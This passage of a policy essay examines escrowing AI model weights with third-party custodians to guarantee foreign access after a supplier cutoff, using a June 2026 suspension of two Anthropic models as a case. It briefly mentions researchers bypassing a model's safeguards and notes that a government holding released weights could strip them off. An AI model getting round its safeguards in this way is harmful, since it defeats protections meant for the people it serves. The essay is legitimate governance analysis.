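The holder could respond in smaller steps if it ran the model itself and gave the beneficiary access over the internet. It could then supply only the missing part of the service and stop when the supplier restored it. It would also keep the power to monitor and limit use, which it would lose by releasing the weights. But it would need a data center and staff, and it would have to decide every day which uses to allow. It would have far more discretion than the Dutch and Algerian banks had, which would expose it to pressure. Running the model is probably still the better choice for a short or partial cutoff, since the beneficiary would keep any released weights after the dispute ended.

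### The need for computing hardware

Americans could spend money from the Security Account as soon as it reached them, but weights are usable only with suitable software and a large number of specialized chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary hard drives. Running the model is much harder, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips to do it. They call possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient" for a fallback.

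Most governments can afford the chips for one such installation. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. But one installation can serve only a limited number of people at once. For a national facility that could run models for government and critical infrastructure, they estimate a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

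A country would have to build this facility before a cutoff. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models, and Abecassis and colleagues say that, in practice, having enough of it means having American-made chips. A government that wanted to cut off a model could also block chip exports. Chips already installed in the beneficiary's country would be much harder to take away, though the facility would still need spare parts.

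The deposit should also include the software that runs the model, the safeguards the supplier uses with it, and instructions for engineers who have never worked with it. The beneficiary should rehearse with a downloadable model of similar size, to test its own chips and staff without exposing the deposited weights.

### How quickly a deposit loses its value

Unlike the Security Account, which earned interest that helped to refill it, model weights earn nothing and lose value as better models appear. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that improved methods alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the deposited model after two years with about an eighth of the computing power.

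A deposit also has to compete with models that anyone can download for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares downloadable and closed models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days before, so the downloadable models were about three months behind.

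Suppose that this gap stays at 93 days and that a supplier deposits its best model every six months, or 182 days. For the first 93 days, the deposit is better than anything the beneficiary could download. For the other 89 days, a free model is at least as good. The deposit therefore offers no advantage in capability for 49 percent of the time. Whenever the interval is longer than the gap, the rule is:

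share of time without an advantage = 1 − gap ÷ interval

The result depends heavily on which downloadable models the beneficiary can use. By a different measure, the research group Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index. That figure matters to countries that avoid Chinese models or might have to. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that the United States was considering restricting access to Chinese models.

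| Time between refreshes | Gap of 93 days | Gap of four months | Gap of 177 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six months | 49% | 33% | 3% |
| One year | 75% | 67% | 52% |

These percentages assume that a cutoff is equally likely on any day, which is favorable to the escrow. The supplier or its government chooses the date and could wait until just before a refresh was due. With six-month refreshes, the beneficiary would then receive a model about three months behind the best free one. The guarantee depends on the oldest deposit the beneficiary could receive, so the refresh interval should be well below the gap. With monthly refreshes and a gap of 93 days, even the oldest deposit would be about two months ahead of the free models.

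The gap varies because downloadable models catch up in jumps. Raschka's dates show this for two models. Claude Fable 5 reached its score on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that score by 4 November, so a deposit of Fable 5 could have stayed ahead for up to 148 days. Fable 5.1 reached its score on 1 September, and Kimi matched it on 4 November, only 64 days later.

A fixed refresh schedule would have worked badly here. With six-month refreshes, a holder that received Fable 5 on 9 June would have kept it until 8 December, even though Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. Requiring new weights within 30 days of each release to customers would make more sense, and would have put Fable 5.1 in escrow by 1 October. This rule would also be as easy to apply as the $500 million floor, because it only requires comparing two dates.

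A general index misses some reasons to want an old deposit. A government may have built its software around one supplier's model, and switching to a free one takes work. Free models may also lag further behind on particular tasks than the index shows. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, which included 41 tests based on recent flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in about 20 of the tests. A country that wanted help defending its networks might prefer a closed model several months old to a free one. But concern about such abilities reportedly prompted the American order of June 2026, so a government would be least willing to release these weights.

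### Checking that the deposit is the promised model

A bank can verify a deposit of money by counting it, but someone who receives a file of several trillion numbers cannot tell by looking whether it is the supplier's best model, last year's model or random numbers.

A file fingerprint, also called a cryptographic hash, solves part of this problem. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one number in the file gives a completely different string. Building a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If the supplier states the fingerprint of its current model, the holder can compute the deposit's fingerprint and check whether the two match.

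A match shows only that the holder has the file the supplier named. The supplier could name an older model and keep serving a better one to its customers. To rule this out, the holder needs evidence about the model those customers are using.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar problem, in which countries test each other's models and want to be sure they have the right one. It suggests using secure areas inside AI chips that run only code both sides have approved and hide the data from both. If the weights in the secure area during the test match those in daily use, the right model was tested.

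In a weight escrow, the holder could check the deposit against the supplier's public service. The supplier runs that service on secure chips, which report the fingerprint of the weights they have loaded. The holder loads the deposit onto its own secure chips, which decrypt it internally and report its fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, the holder sends the same secret set of questions to the deposited model and the public service. The answers may differ, since model output is often partly random, but the scores should be close.

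The questions matter because the secure chips might fail. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state, which is the kind of opponent a holder would have to worry about. A supplier that faked a fingerprint would still have to deposit a model that performed as well as its public one. The comparison also gives some protection against sabotage. To pass off a model with a hidden flaw as its current one, the supplier would have to serve the same flawed model to its own customers or defeat the secure chips.

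The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as the promised model. A supplier may serve a compressed version of its weights to save money, or send easy questions to a smaller model. A genuine deposit could then fail to match the model being served, and a dishonest supplier could use these practices to excuse a false deposit.

### Dividing the key

Encryption can keep the holder from using the weights it stores. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can use them outside approved environments until an oversight body grants a key. Model locking is meant to prevent unauthorized deployment, but an escrow could use the same technique by having the holder store the encrypted weights and other institutions keep the key.

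If one institution had the whole key, it could release the model improperly or refuse to release it at all. A standard method divides the key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. It treats the key as the starting point of a curve:

y = k + ax + bx²

Here k is the key, and a and b are random numbers that nobody keeps. Each custodian receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore k, but two points are consistent with every possible key. Suppose the first three custodians hold 10, 15 and 22, the values at x = 1, 2 and 3. These values rise by 5 and then by 7, so the rise from x = 0 to x = 1 must be 3, and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. Real keys are far longer, and the arithmetic uses whole numbers within a fixed range.

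Letting any three of five custodians release the weights would improve on the Security Account, where either Algeria's central bank or the Depositary could have stalled a payment by doing nothing. Suppose each custodian has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing a proper release. If all five had to agree, the release would fail 41 percent of the time. If any three were enough, it would fail less than 1 percent of the time, because at least three would have to refuse. An improper release would be just as unlikely if each custodian had an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure.

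The figures depend on the custodians acting independently, which governments often don't. Three custodians in allied countries might all give in to the same threat, so neither the supplier's allies nor the beneficiary's should hold three of the five parts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with escrow of people's identities, also finds that divided-key designs resist abuse better than escrow with a state. It adds that nobody should use state escrow where courts cannot restrain the escrow authority.

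Dividing the key also reduces the extra risk of theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a scale of five security levels and says that no AI company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. By that standard, the supplier's own data centers were a weak point in 2024. An encrypted copy with its key divided among five other places is a less attractive target than a copy in daily use. The danger is greatest during tests, when the secure chips rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. The tests should still start from the custodians' parts, because otherwise a supplier could deposit the right file and hand out parts of the wrong key.

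The weights released to the beneficiary could be encrypted so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. If the hardware protections worked, copying would be much harder and a release would be less final. The beneficiary would also have to trust that the supplier's government could not disable the chips remotely, which would be hard when most of them are American designs.

### Escrow as a forfeit

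Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative answers is that it could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it made such a threat. Losing the assets would be the penalty, so the threatened country would not need to be able to use them, whereas the beneficiary of a weight escrow needs the weights themselves.

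The first of three difficulties is deciding when to return the assets. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, the United States could wait, collect them and then attack. The third party could instead return them a set time after the United States reached some level of AI development, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

An AI supplier does not need its weights back, since it still has them. But it could similarly wait for the deposit to lose its value, by stopping its refreshes until the deposit fell behind the free models and then cutting off access. On Raschka's figures, this would take about three months. Iran's default did damage much more slowly, because the money left in the account kept covering awards for years. A missed refresh would therefore need a consequence within weeks.

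The second difficulty is setting a forfeit large enough to deter violations but small enough to be politically acceptable. Powerful AI might also make a country so rich that it would no longer care about losing a sum that seems enormous today. Patell and Guest suggest raising the amount over time or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

They also model a promise that a state loses something by breaking. An aggressive state keeps the promise only if V ≤ m, where V is its gain from breaking it and m is its loss. Model weights would make a poor forfeit because the supplier keeps its own copy, so m is small. If the deposit is instead meant to guarantee access, it has to be good enough to replace the service, but it does not have to outweigh the supplier's gain from a cutoff. That makes it much easier to decide how much to deposit.

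The remaining difficulty is that a country with very powerful AI might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the third party could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time. That defense would backfire in a weight escrow, because the supplier has no use for the holder's copy and would be glad to see it destroyed. A better defense is to keep encrypted copies in several countries, which is cheap for weights and was impossible for Iran's dollars.

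Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is that the United States could house a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for its own work. The United States would lose little while it kept its promise, so the chips could stay there indefinitely and nobody would have to decide when to return them. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest stress that such ideas are well outside current security policy and that it is far from obvious that the United States should adopt them.

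The chips would be more useful for guaranteeing access if the host seized them intact. A supplier could run part of its ordinary service from a data center in the holder's country, with the encrypted weights stored nearby. After a cutoff, the host would take over the chips and run the released model on them for the beneficiary. The supplier would lose expensive chips, and the beneficiary would have hardware that could run the model. The arrangement would need a host that both sides trusted not to seize the chips for its own purposes, and a way to stop the supplier from disabling them before announcing the cutoff.

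## Deciding that access was cut off and releasing the weights

Algeria's central bank paid when the Tribunal's President sent it an award, so it never had to decide whether Iran had broken a promise. A weight escrow also needs a condition that the holder can check, and "the supplier cut off access" is much harder to check than an award. The suspension of two American models in June 2026 is a useful test because it is the closest thing to a cutoff so far.

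### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter requiring a license for foreign access, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Within hours Anthropic switched off both models, for Americans as well as foreigners.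 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models would stay available.

The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department's export-control chief later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

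| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a license, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask who can restore access, and by what criteria |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 |
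| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The group cleared on 26 June included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

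Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Any foreign partners using Mythos 5 waited longer, because at the end of June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

### Whether it would count as a cutoff

Whether access has been cut off depends first on whether an agreement looks at the purpose of an interruption or its effect. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* suggests that the government may mainly have wanted the models offline, although Britain's AI Security Institute also reportedly lost its access because of the order.

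Both may be right, but the purpose of a cutoff would be a poor condition for releasing the weights. A beneficiary would have to prove what American officials wanted, using a letter that gave no specific reasons. A custodian can check for itself whether access was cut off by sending requests to the service from the beneficiary's country and recording whether it responds.

The agreement still needs careful wording. The June letter required a license for foreign access rather than forbidding it outright, so an agreement that covered only a "ban" might not have applied. Foreign users also lost only Fable 5, which had come out three days before, while Anthropic's older models kept working. A promise of "the supplier's best public model" would have covered Fable 5, but a promise of "an advanced model" probably would not have.

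A supplier must also be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. But if the supplier's government can decide what counts as dangerous, this exception could excuse almost any cutoff. A better test is whether customers in the supplier's own country lose the model too, because a government that sincerely thinks a model is too dangerous to use should be willing to take it away from its own companies.

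On this test, the exception would have covered both models at first, because Americans lost access too, even though the order applied only to foreign nationals. From 26 June it would no longer have covered Mythos 5, because American organizations had the model back and foreign ones did not. The exception should also expire after a fixed time, such as 30 days, unless independent experts confirm the danger. Otherwise a government that could do without a model at home could keep it from everyone else indefinitely.

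Giving the supplier 30 days to deposit each new model would also have been too slow. Fable 5's weights would have been due on 9 July, eight days after the service returned. In June the custodian would have held an older model that customers could still use, so the escrow would have been useless. The supplier should therefore deposit the weights no later than the day of release. This rule should cover limited releases too, because a selected group was using a Mythos model months before Fable 5 came out.

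*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), signed by four members of Congress, asked for the criteria and timeline for restoring access, and who would decide. An access agreement should settle these points before anything goes wrong. American policy still doesn't settle them publicly. The government reportedly finished a framework for advanced models in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

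### What a late decision is worth

Case A28 took 2,638 days from filing to decision, about 139 times as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. A creditor can often tolerate such a delay, because a tribunal can add interest. At 10 percent simple interest, the initial rate on Avco's debt to Iran, $1 million would earn about $720,000 in that time.

Extra access later can make up for some lost access. An office that could not translate its documents in June could catch up in July if the supplier gave it more capacity. But a security team that needed the model in June to find a flaw before attackers did would gain nothing from using it twice as much in July. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. Money could compensate those affected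 if someone could measure the damage, but it would not restore the service at the time they needed it.

After seven years the weights would be almost worthless. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model kept halving every eight months, a developer could by then match the deposited model with about 1/1,800 of the original amount.

A tribunal may also find that the promise has expired. France had agreed with New Zealand to keep two French agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but it kept them in Paris. Arbitrators ruled in April 1990 that France had broken the agreement. By then the three years were over, so they could not order France to send the agents back. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal discussed this case in its 2004 decision and pointed out that Iran's duty to top up the Security Account was still in force. A promise of access for two or three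 years could easily expire before a tribunal ruled on it.

### Automatic release, a tribunal or temporary access

The fastest remedy would be automatic release, in which the custodian hands over the weights without a hearing once the service has failed for a set time. This would leave no decision-maker to pressure and might deter a government from ordering a cutoff. But the June letter went out three days after the models' release, without an interagency review, and officials acting that quickly might not consider what a foreign custodian would do.

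The danger is releasing the weights on a false alarm. The service might have failed because of a technical fault, or the beneficiary might have blocked its own connection to get the weights. Testing from several countries would help identify a fault, but it would help less with deliberate blocking, since a cutoff of one country can look the same from outside as that country blocking itself.

The supplier could not undo a mistaken release, which would also give away more than it had promised. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a government that received Fable 5's weights and removed the safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. It could also run the model without the new classifier, which is separate from the weights.

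Release on a tribunal's decision makes such mistakes less likely, since both sides can present evidence first. But a beneficiary with a good case has no service while it waits. Tribunals can shorten the wait with interim measures. In February 1983, for instance, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had not yet decided a claim when it asked Iran to seek a pause in an Iranian court case. However, an interim order to release weights would be as irreversible as a final one.

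With temporary access, the custodian keeps the weights and runs the model for the beneficiary during the case. Belfield describes a related arrangement in which allied countries develop a model together, and a licensed operator in each country receives the weights and offers access to local users. The custodian's chips and staff would be idle most of the time, so it could limit the cost by serving only government offices and critical infrastructure.

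| Method | Cost of wrongly giving access | Cost of wrongly refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | The supplier permanently loses control of a copy, perhaps because of a technical fault | The beneficiary gets nothing if the test misses a partial cutoff |
| Release on a tribunal's decision | The loss is just as permanent, but less likely | The beneficiary has no service during the case and may receive an outdated model |
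| Temporary access | The supplier loses some fees and control until the custodian stops | The beneficiary relies on weaker models until the tribunal corrects the mistake |

A simple calculation shows how much evidence each remedy should require. Let p be the probability that the supplier has really broken its promise, W the cost of wrongly giving access and R the cost of wrongly refusing it. Giving access has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and refusing it has an expected cost of pR. Giving access is therefore the better choice when:

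p > W ÷ (W + R)

Suppose a wrongful release would do 20 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The tribunal should then release the weights only if it is more than 95 percent sure of a breach. If temporary access given by mistake does a quarter as much harm as a wrongful refusal, being 20 percent sure is enough to grant it. These ratios are only examples, but they show why a tribunal that is 60 percent sure should grant temporary access and keep the weights in escrow.

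Temporary access also weakens the case for releasing the weights later. If temporary access removes nine-tenths of the harm from a refusal, R falls to a tenth, and the certainty required for release rises from 95 to 99.5 percent. Release then makes sense mainly as a fallback if the custodian can no longer run the model.

Both downsides shrink once free models perform as well as the deposited one. After a cutoff has lasted a year, an agreement could reasonably allow the weights to be released to a government that still needs time to move its software to another model.

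### An illustration of a dispute

The following case is invented, and its deadlines and sums are suggestions. A company has promised a foreign government access to its best public model. The company's own government has joined the agreement by treaty and deposited $50 million in cash with a custodian in a third country. The custodian also holds the weights and has the chips to run them.

The agreement defines a cutoff as a total of 72 hours without service within any 90-day period, so a short restoration does not reset the count. Three arbitrators hear disputes. Each government appoints one, and those two choose the third in advance, so that nobody can delay a case by refusing to make an appointment.

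| Date in 2028 | Event | Consequence written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The supplier releases a model and deposits its weights | The custodian tests the deposit |
| 3 April | The supplier's government forbids it to serve foreigners, deposit weights or help the custodian | The 72-hour clock starts |
| 4 April | The beneficiary files a complaint | The panel has 20 days for an interim ruling and 60 for a final one |
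| 6 April | The service has been down for 72 hours | The custodian starts temporary access |
| 24 April | The panel finds that customers in the supplier's country still have the model | The safety exception does not apply, and temporary access continues |
| 1 May | The supplier releases a newer model at home but does not deposit it | A seven-day grace period starts |
| 8 May | The grace period ends | The custodian pays the beneficiary $1 million a day from the cash deposit |
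| 2 June | The panel rules that the supplier's government has broken the agreement | Temporary access continues until the service returns |

The supplier did nothing to help after 3 April, but the beneficiary still had a working model three days later. The supplier's government cannot use its own order as a defense, because it promised in the treaty not to block access. The supplier obeyed its own country's law and pays no penalty. If the supplier had been responsible for the cash deposit, its government could have broken the promise at the supplier's expense.

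By 2 June the custodian has paid out $25 million. The beneficiary can use it to buy another supplier's service, since the model in escrow is no longer the latest. The payment does not depend, as a fine would, on the supplier's government sending money after it has decided to break the agreement. The cash would last 50 days at this rate, so the panel can rule before it runs out.

The final ruling comes on 2 June, 59 days after the complaint. By then the deposited weights are 93 days old, which is how far the best downloadable models lagged in December 2026. Even a two-month case would therefore use up most of the deposit's advantage, so the beneficiary gains more from temporary access on 6 April than from winning the final ruling.

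A supplier could also keep providing the service but stop depositing updated weights, which would gradually weaken the beneficiary's guarantee. After the seven-day grace period, the beneficiary should pay its fees to the custodian, which would pass them on once the supplier deposited the missing weights. This resembles the American proposal in Case A28 to pay Iran's awards into the Security Account, but it is easier to carry out because the beneficiary controls the payments and needs no tribunal's permission.

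If the supplier has still deposited nothing after 30 days, the custodian should start running the last deposited model alongside the ordinary service. The beneficiary could then move its most important work to that model while it is still better than the free ones.

The agreement should also cover other failures. If the supplier or its government does not take part, the panel should decide without them, as the drafters of the Algiers Accords planned in case Iran stayed away. If the panel misses its deadline, temporary access should continue, so that a party cannot win by delaying the case. If the custodian can no longer run the model, a second custodian in another country should take over within days. The beneficiary should receive the weights only if that fails. A beneficiary that fakes a cutoff should lose its temporary access and its right to a release.

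If these terms had applied to Fable 5 and the weights had been deposited on 9 June, temporary access would have started on the evening of 15 June and ended on 1 July. The beneficiary would have gone without the model for three days instead of 19, and the weights would have stayed with the custodian. The safety exception would have been the main obstacle, because Americans had also lost Fable 5. One solution is to let temporary access continue during a safety dispute but block the disputed kind of request. In June, that would have meant blocking requests to find software flaws while allowing translation, research and most office work.

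### Keeping the custodian beyond the order's reach

These terms work only if the custodian already has the weights. Iran's money was similarly in the Dutch bank before the Tribunal had made any award against Iran. American law makes early deposit more important, because the government would have a stronger legal basis for stopping a deposit than for stopping the service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Giving someone access to the weights probably does count, and Rozenshtein also calls them the cleanest fit for export controls.

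The license for the deposit has to cover everything the custodian may later do. The June letter applied to exports from the United States and to re-exports, which are transfers from one foreign country to another. A custodian that received weights lawfully could therefore still break American rules by passing them to the beneficiary. The United States would need to approve custody, temporary access and release together, and promise in the treaty not to withdraw that approval during a dispute.

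An American custodian would be a poor choice even with a good contract, because it could receive the same kind of letter that Anthropic did. American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a custodian in California might have had to keep some of its engineers away from the weights.

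A foreign custodian could still face American pressure if it had customers, offices or investments in the United States. The Settlement Bank avoided most of this pressure because it was a new company with a single task. The custodian's country could also pass a law forbidding the custodian to obey a foreign order to stop access or destroy the weights, much as a Dutch decree ordered bailiffs to refuse creditors' papers.

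That would be firmer than a company's promise to go to court. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has pledged to sue if a government orders it to suspend its services in Europe. But a customer would have no service while the case was pending unless a judge acted at once. Fable 5 came back eight days after the lawsuit of 23 June was filed.

It would be harder to give the custodian as little discretion as the Depositary had. Starting temporary access needs no judgment, because the 72-hour test is mechanical, but running the model means handling requests that might be dangerous. For those requests, the custodian should apply the supplier's published rules and safeguards as they stood on the day of the deposit, so that it would not have to decide for itself what a foreign government may do with the model. The panel could change those rules if someone found a serious flaw.

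Washington seems unlikely to agree to any of this. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the order, considers a bargain over access most viable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, suggests that countries offer data centers cheap power in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the guarantee would lose the electricity supply to an expensive data center.

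The host could carry out this threat without a tribunal, since it controls the power supply. But the threat is against the company, which in June opposed the order and still complied within hours. Leicht expects companies with money at stake abroad to lobby their government against restrictions. Lobbying might prevent some orders, but it would not keep a model running on the day an order arrived.
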